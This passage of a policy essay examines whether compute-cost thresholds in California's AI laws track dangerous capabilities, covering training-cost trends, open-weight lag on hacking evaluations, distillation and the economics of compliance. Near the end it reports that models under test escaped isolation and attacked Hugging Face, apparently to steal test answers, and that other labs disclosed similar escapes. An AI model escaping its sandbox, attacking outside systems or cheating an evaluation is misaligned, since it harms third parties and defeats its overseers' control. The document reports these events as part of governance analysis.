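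The large savings came from two changes that matter more as runs get bigger. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. In 2022 researchers corrected a mistake in how developers divided their compute between making a model larger and giving it more text. The mistake had wasted little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones.

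Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. They estimate that methods became about 3,360 times more efficient at this size between 2012 and 2023, and that the two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of better hardware. The 3,360-fold gain is measured against an enormous LSTM that nobody trained, so it is a poor guide to how much cheaper it became to copy the models that people had actually built in 2012.

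To match a $100 million model by training from scratch, a developer with $10,000 would need methods that use compute 10,000 times as efficiently as today's. A technique that improves efficiency mainly in very large runs doesn't help that developer, and it widens the lead of richer ones. If most future progress is of this kind, a dangerous model trained from scratch for $10,000 is further off than the table suggests, and a fixed compute threshold would stay useful for longer.

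The evidence for this is thin, however. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and 10^18 FLOP costs about $2 at the B300 price. In the first version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, 100,000 times the size of their largest run, and got a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. In the revised version, the total is about a sixth of that. A $10,000 run, about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, is close to the top of the extrapolated range, so it would already get most of the transformer's benefit. For someone trying to copy a frontier model, it matters more whether the savings keep growing between roughly 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and the experiments stopped far below that range.

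There are some signs that algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to two papers on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20, and in both the saving grows with the size of the run. Forethought also thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from which of its attempts succeed, probably works much better in large models. A model that almost never solves a problem produces very few successes to reinforce. But nobody has measured this effect cleanly.

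Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text, by contrast, helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training, so their results can't rule out large savings for small developers from either. But improvements in data and design together made the small models that Patel and Han trained only 1.57 times more efficient each year. They say this is probably an underestimate, partly because they tested no synthetic data and because some techniques help only in larger runs.

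Small developers might also make faster progress if more people worked on their problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains mostly favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers facing a lasting shortage of compute might develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A small developer who distils a large model also benefits from techniques that only work at large scale, because the large model was built with them. The argument from scale therefore casts more doubt on a $10,000 model trained from scratch than on a $10,000 model distilled from a larger one.

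The same research suggests that Calvin's other worry, a sudden 10,000-fold jump, is unlikely. The transformer was the largest single improvement that Gundlach and colleagues identified, and they estimate that it gave about a 77-fold gain at the scale of training runs in 2017. Ho's essay lists a study with estimates of 5-fold to 30-fold for individual post-training techniques. The future could differ mainly because AI systems now do part of the research. Tadepalli simulated this with the amount of hardware and the number of human researchers fixed, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulation runs. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty by far was how fast efficiency is improving.

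### What low-cost models have cost

Reported training costs provide a rough check on the table. The most famous is DeepSeek-V3's, from December 2024. According to Introl's *DeepSeek V4*, which cites the company's technical report, the full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. In November 2025, CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had cost $4.6 million. Bloomberg Opinion's *Are DeepSeek Moments Now the New Normal?* notes that a member of Moonshot's team later said this was not "an official number".

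DeepSeek's next major model was not cheaper. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The usual approximation gives 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is about a tenth of the legal threshold. Training it on B300s at the November price would cost around $21 million. Like most developers, DeepSeek used better methods to make a stronger model instead of a cheaper one. The training costs of successive models therefore reflect what companies choose to spend, and are weak evidence of how fast the cost of a fixed capability is falling.

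The fall in cost has to be measured between models of similar ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) states that a developer could spend single-digit millions of dollars in 2026 to replicate a model that had cost tens of millions in 2023. A tenfold fall over three years is only about 2.2-fold a year. If the original model cost $50 million and the price of compute stayed the same, a threefold gain in training efficiency each year would cut the cost to about $1.9 million after three years, a tenfold gain to $50,000 and a sixtyfold gain to $230. The $230 figure can't be right for a model trained from scratch, since the $73 Karpathy spent in 2026 only produced a model equal to GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019.

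Two other models from 2026 were trained on smaller budgets. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model that took about 250,000 chip-hours and 5.7 × 10^22 operations, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Most of that time was on A100s, which are now old, and the same number of operations on B300s would cost roughly $125,000. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a model on consumer graphics chips for less than $5,090, but its target was to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. Several thousand dollars can therefore now buy a model comparable to a small one from two years earlier. These costs are much more consistent with a twofold or threefold yearly fall than a sixtyfold one, at least for developers who do their own pre-training.

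The headline figures also usually leave out staff, experiments and failed runs. *It's All Training* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of a project to generate synthetic training text. The project used 16,044 hours on H100 chips, but only 6,145 of them went to producing the final text. The other 62% went to exploratory work. The total excludes the project's calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote examples for training the smaller models that generated the text. It also excludes what Google had spent on training Gemini.

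It is just as hard to tell which teacher models DeepSeek used. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation between its own models when post-training V4. Many people suspect that DeepSeek also distilled American models, but its technical report doesn't confirm this.

A developer who only wants to copy a model can avoid many of these costs. One with a published recipe doesn't have to repeat the experiments that led to it, and one who can query a strong model doesn't have to train its own to use as a teacher. The $5.6 million figure for V3 is well below what DeepSeek must have spent developing the model, but may be more than a later developer would need to reproduce it.

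## Do dangerous abilities appear first in expensive models, and how soon do they spread?

When training gets cheaper, small developers can afford abilities that only rich ones had before, and rich developers can build more capable models for the same money. A $100 million threshold covers a dangerous ability when it first appears only if a developer above the threshold reaches it first. How much this helps depends on how long other developers take to catch up.

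### Why the biggest spenders tend to be first

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown modelled this process in a working paper, summarised in Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. They separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of ability costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount every year gets better models.

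Suppose a company with $100 million trains a model with a dangerous ability. A company with $10 million can later afford to train a model with the same ability, but by then the larger company has a newer model that may be more dangerous. If both companies have equally good methods and their budgets stay fixed, the delay is the time it takes for efficiency gains to cut the cost of a given ability tenfold. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would keep the smaller company one year behind for as long as progress continues at that rate.

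Neither assumption quite holds. Leading developers lengthen the delay by keeping some of their methods secret and by continuing to raise their budgets. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Followers can shorten the delay by copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs. They also catch up wherever ability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now improves them very little. Something similar could happen with harmful abilities. Once a widely available model is good enough to help cause a disaster, the leading company's better model offers little protection unless it can be used for defence.

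### What a head start is worth

Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to others. Computer security shows how defenders can use this period. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

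Finding a software flaw protects people only once they have installed the fix. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before the finished update reaches users, and in that interval attackers can use the code to locate the flaw. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

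In other fields a head start may help much less. Heim and Pilz single out biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that even a superior model would not protect people. Software companies can release a fix overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. Heim and Pilz want governments to watch for early signs of such abilities and prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control of access to compute.

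By the summer, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already agreed with the Five Eyes security agencies that governments could no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to benign users. That conclusion was somewhat early, because the best downloadable model in June still performed well below Mythos Preview. Defenders had about two more months before a downloadable model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

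### Does training compute track danger?

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as the measure because it is linked to capability and risk. They add that the measure is hard to cheat, since cutting a training run to stay under a threshold usually produces a weaker and therefore safer model. More capable models also attract more users, so a failure harms more people.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones, and the lab made the same case in a primer for policymakers. Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators can adjust a threshold as it does, and that a threshold is only a first filter. Hooker's comparisons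 are between models from different years, so they illustrate the access effect. They are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but they don't show that small models acquire new abilities before large ones do.

Governor Newsom raised a broader objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He warned that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people would use a model, for instance in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

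Newsom had a point about biology. Heim and Pilz acknowledge that specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host could help somebody develop a biological weapon, and may need little compute. Heim and Koessler would leave such models to other rules, and they discuss separate thresholds for particular fields. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. That much computing costs about $222,000 at the B300's index price in November 2026. The danger of small biological models is a reason to write a second rule for them, but a weak reason to reject a rule for large general models. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, has no lower threshold for biology.

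A different objection is that developers and users can now make a model more capable after training by letting it work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by the firm Lyptus Research. With a budget of 2 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens and no further training, it had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

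But longer running time also helps strong models, and it does not always let weaker ones catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 up to 100 million tokens to break into a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Such a run cost about $85 on Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost anybody can afford the extra running time at those prices, so attackers differ mostly in which model they can get.

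A compute threshold can also miss abilities that come from post-training. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, arguing that later training adds little to the total. By that measure, GLM-5.3 would have the same training compute as GLM-5.2, despite being more capable.

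GLM-5.3 probably falls below the legal threshold as well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters. Even if the model used all of them on every token and Z.ai trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, pre-training would have taken about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. Post-training would have had to add more than half that amount to reach the threshold of 10^26.

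So compute has been better at predicting who reaches a hacking ability first than who has it six months later. Mythos Preview came from one of the largest spenders in the industry, and GLM-5.3 followed it. The evidence that compute predicts who gets there first is indirect, because the leading companies seldom publish how much compute they used for a particular model. Outsiders can observe that the most capable models in AISI's tests since 2023 have always been closed ones from well-funded developers.

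### How far behind are downloadable models?

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough measure of how long an ability stays under its developer's control. Researchers have measured this lag in several ways.

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many benchmarks to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the best downloadable model was then 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

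The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a defender because it measures how long that level of ability was available only through a company's servers. But it leaves out any time when the company had the model and the public did not. For example, Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders would not have started Raschka's count.

Other general measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's capabilities index showed an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Public benchmarks may understate the lag, because developers can train towards tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public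 tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was six months behind, and thought its benchmark scores were probably better than its practical performance.

AISI tested models' computer security skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it only matched a model from nearly seven months earlier, but AISI trusts that comparison less because it had fewer networks than tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

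| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined benchmarks, December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
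| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks completed | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag looks longer for hacking than for general ability, but the difference may come from the choice of tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the lag for GLM-5.2 was shorter for hacking, where the model matched a closed model from February 2026, than for overall ability, where it matched one from December 2025.

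It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's latest figure is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. In Raschka's data, the lag at release rose from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1.

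The followers that close the gap within months are large companies such as Amazon, so these short lags do not show that cheap training runs can catch up as fast. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and methods are equally good, a follower four months behind the leader spends nearly half as much, and one seven months behind spends about a quarter. Distillation or better methods could lower those shares, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model when it came out. People with $10,000 catch up at the same time as these companies because the companies publish the weights.

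### One ability, from closed model to download

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, can be used to track how a single ability spreads. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has a deliberate attack route and no defenders. Success therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly protected networks once it is inside, but provides little evidence about how it would perform against well-defended ones.

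Mythos Preview was the first model to finish (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished too (Digital Today). In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that succeeded twice as often as the original (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The first downloadable model to finish was Kimi K3, in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

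| 2026 | Model | Weights | Complete takeovers | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | None | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 2 of 10 | – |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Closed | 6 of 10 | – |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Open | None | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, 111 days later. Judged by the first complete takeover, the ability would therefore become downloadable in under four months. But Kimi K3's average progress was closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was already about five months old. The averages are probably the better guide, because each model had only ten runs and the difference between one success and three could easily be chance.

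Kimi K3 was also much weaker at building exploits. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap a month later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. But Z.ai also thought the model risky enough to hold back the weights for two weeks after announcing it on August 14, so that it could test and strengthen the safeguards. A downloadable model therefore nearly matched Mythos Preview, at least on this task, between four and five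 months after Mythos Preview appeared.

By the end of the year the closed models had advanced further, much as Pilz, Heim and Brown's model predicts. AISI had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. On December 1 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the part they were told to attack in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A configuration error had given the models an easier start than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching. AISI expects that open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

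A few months helps a software company repair flaws, but it is very little time for a legislature. SB 1047 took almost seven months to pass the California Assembly. Greenblatt hoped that expensive models would give governments a warning, and for hacking they so far have. But a state that started drafting a bill when the warning came would probably finish after the weights were public, much as Calvin feared.

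### How an ability spreads

Training a new model from scratch is the slowest way to acquire an ability, and the only one where the original cost of training protects the public for long.

Distillation is quicker because the leader's model supplies much of the training material. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same report, an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason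 that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

The outside evidence fits the second account better. Mowshowitz thought that Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude to make Kimi K3, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story" because the model's size explained much of its improvement. Z.ai's practice environments for GLM-5.3 are another source of ability that doesn't depend on copying answers. If distillation explains most of the catching up, American companies could lengthen their head start considerably by blocking customers who query their models in bulk, but the gain would be smaller if distillation is one cause among several.

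Theft could remove the head start. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, as would those of a closed model of similar size. A thief would pay for the break-in but not for the training. However, a government or criminal group that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so a theft might give the ability to one more group rather than to millions of people.

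An ability spreads furthest when a model's weights are published, though a downloaded copy can still be hard to run. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla recommends 64 or more. Mozilla also found that the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index, a much bigger gap than the usual four-month figure suggests. These hardware requirements keep the most capable open models off home computers for a while, but in August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within about a year.

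But users don't have to own the hardware. Eight B300s, which are similar to the GB300, rent for about $58 an hour at the November index price, and hosting companies sell access to popular open models by the token. Neither price depends on whether the developer spent $5 million or $500 million on training. Safeguards are little obstacle, because anyone with a model's weights can remove them cheaply.

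Downloading also gives the next developer a more capable model to start from. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had already released under a licence that lets anyone modify it. In principle, another laboratory could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and trained it further for the same purpose, though it would still have needed skilled people and perhaps a lot of compute for the post-training.

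## Which developers have reason to obey a state law?

Calvin wanted California to set its threshold at the level of resources where a state law "can shape behaviour". Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that people and companies obey a law when they would lose more by breaking it than by obeying it. On that assumption, we can roughly predict which developers a state can influence and compare the prediction with what companies have done since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

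### What it costs to break a law

The standard account comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when it promises more than any other use of the same time and money. The expected benefit is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into satisfaction, so the formula can cover people who like or dislike risk. For someone indifferent to risk, it reduces to Y − p × f, and a 10% chance of a $1 million fine deters that person as much as a 1% chance of a $10 million fine. Catching offenders takes staff and time, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, so a state would seem to do best by catching very few offenders and imposing enormous fines on them.

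Larger fines can make up for rare detection only if offenders can pay them. People are "judgment-proof" when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that somebody with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. A state that rarely catches small developers therefore can't compensate with bigger fines, because any amount beyond their assets has no further effect.

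How much a developer's limited assets weaken its reason to test depends on the kind of liability. Suppose that $1 million of extra testing would halve a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster. The testing is worth doing because it prevents an expected $2.5 million of harm. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Testing then saves it 0.5% of what it could be made to pay, so it will test only if it has more than $200 million to lose. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Testing then saves the full 1%, so a developer with just over $100 million has reason to test. A developer with $30,000 would save at most $300, so neither rule gives it a reason to test.

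SB 1047 used the negligence standard of reasonable care. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that ordinary negligence law probably covers AI catastrophes already, and that the bill was partly meant to remind companies of this. SB 53 has no comparable provision. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the legislature traded away liability after the technology industry lobbied against it. SB 53 still subjects large developers to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Any company with more than $500 million in revenue can pay that fine, and it may be too small for such a company to notice.

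Calvin relied much more on the size of California's market. He suggested that a company will leave the state only if complying costs more than its California customers bring in, and he thought complying with SB 1047 would cost far less than that. A small state such as Montana has less leverage. But companies prefer to sell the same product everywhere, so one big state's rules can change what customers get in other states. SB 1047 also applied to companies based in California, so to escape it Meta would have had to move its headquarters as well as end its sales there.

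Putting these pieces together, a developer has reason to comply when

cost of complying < p × (the smaller of the penalty and the assets within reach) + lost business

Here p is the chance that the state both detects the breach and collects the penalty. The last term is the business in the state that the developer expects to lose by not complying. A company that leaves California to avoid the law loses all of its sales there. A company that stays and quietly breaks the law loses much less, perhaps a few wary customers or some sales during a court-ordered delay.

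### Four developers

This example uses a hypothetical law that applies to every developer, whatever its training costs, and requires serious safety testing. Complying costs a developer 5% of its training bill, the middle of Calvin's single-digit range. If the state catches a breach, it proves ten violations at $1 million each. A developer that doesn't comply also expects to lose 5% of a year's earnings from California. All the figures below are invented to show how the condition works.

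- A large US laboratory spends $300 million on a training run and earns $1 billion a year in California. It has a 50% chance of being caught, because employees and outside critics are watching.
- A US company spends $100 million on a model and publishes the weights. It earns $20 million a year in California, mostly from hosting. Its chance of being caught is 80%, since anybody can download the model and test it.
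- A foreign laboratory spends $20 million and gives its model away. It has $500,000 of assets that a US court could seize and earns the same amount in California each year. The state has a 10% chance of making it pay.
- An individual spends $10,000, has $30,000 in savings, sells nothing and has a 1% chance of being caught.

| Developer | Cost of complying | Expected penalty | Lost business | Complies? |
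|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory | $15 million | $5 million | $50 million | Yes |
| US open-weight company, testing only | $5 million | $8 million | $1 million | Yes |
| The same company, if it must withhold the weights | $100 million | $8 million | $1 million | No |
| Foreign laboratory | $1 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Individual | $500 | $300 | None | No |

The large laboratory complies because of its customers. If the fine were its only concern, it would save $10 million by skipping the tests and accepting the risk. Calvin was therefore right to stress the market, at least for a law with penalties as low as SB 53's.

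The open-weight company will test its model, but it may refuse to act on a bad result. The table assumes that publishing the weights is worth $100 million to the company, perhaps because outside programmers improve the model for free. Withholding them would be cheaper only if the state set a penalty of about $124 million and the company had that much money. The obstacle is the cost of complying, which depends mostly on what the law requires.

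The state can't threaten the foreign laboratory with a large enough loss to make it comply. Even if a court barred it from California altogether, it would lose only $500,000 in sales, which is less than the cost of compliance. It would have reason to comply if it earned more than $19 million a year in the state. A foreign company that sells access to its models in America is therefore easier to influence than one that only gives them away. This comparison leaves aside whether courts would let California enforce such a law abroad.

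The individual is too unlikely to be caught, and has too few assets to lose, to have reason to comply. If compliance cost $500, or 5% of the training bill, a 2% chance of being caught would be enough to make it worthwhile. But that estimate is surely too low for somebody this small, because testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't become 10,000 times cheaper when the model does. If compliance cost $20,000, the state would have to catch two out of every three people who broke the law. Shavell points out that the threat of prison can deter people who have little money to lose, but the state would still have to find them.

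Full compliance also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others. If ten companies can afford to train a dangerous model, there is about a 90% chance that all of them comply. If 1,000 people can afford it, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and one person who publishes the weights can make the model available to everybody. This is the strongest support for Calvin's remark about the $10,000 model. A law that nearly everybody obeys can work well against offenses like speeding, where each violation does separate harm, but still fail to stop a model from spreading.

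The condition also covers developers who spend between Calvin's $10,000 and $100 million on a model. For a US company that spends $5 million, complying would cost $250,000. If the company faced a 50% chance of a single $1 million fine, and could pay it, it would do better to obey. How far a state can regulate a developer depends on the developer's assets, sales and visibility, which training cost indicates only roughly.

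### What companies have done under SB 53

SB 53 requires much less than the imaginary law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they dealt with these risks.

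Much of what companies now publish would probably have appeared without the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told clients that developers would comply with the reporting duty if they already put the required information in their system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The law also requires large developers to summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must send the summary to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that the public has never seen, though the companies make the assessments themselves.

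OpenAI's response shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has changed its conduct or only its paperwork. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control. But it continued to assess its models under its older internal Preparedness Framework. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune, OpenAI calls the older framework the basis of its approach and says the May document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. By that account, the law changed OpenAI's documentation more than its practices.

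The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI hasn't kept to either document. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI seemed to have released it without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In September the group complained that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing the risk levels that the May framework promised. Capital reports that OpenAI again denied breaking the law.

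An outside group could make these complaints only because the company had to publish its rules and, under SB 53, to follow them. In 2024, breaking such a promise would mostly have hurt a company's reputation. But the complaints also show how much enforcement depends on outsiders. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The value of p in the compliance condition is therefore uncertain even for the best-known AI company in the world.

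The most serious incident of the year happened in July, when models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI considered it "far from clear" under all three state laws whether the incident had to be reported.

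OpenAI revealed its part in the attack anyway, after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and those didn't trigger the law either. So some of the year's most useful disclosures were voluntary, or happened because a victim had noticed the attack.

There is better evidence that OpenAI changed its conduct after the attack. Less than a month later, the company said Astra had reached its threshold for critical cybersecurity risk, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. SB 53 is meant to secure this sort of behaviour, since it obliges a company to act on the thresholds in its own framework. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure and might well have paused without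 any law.

California relied on older laws when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

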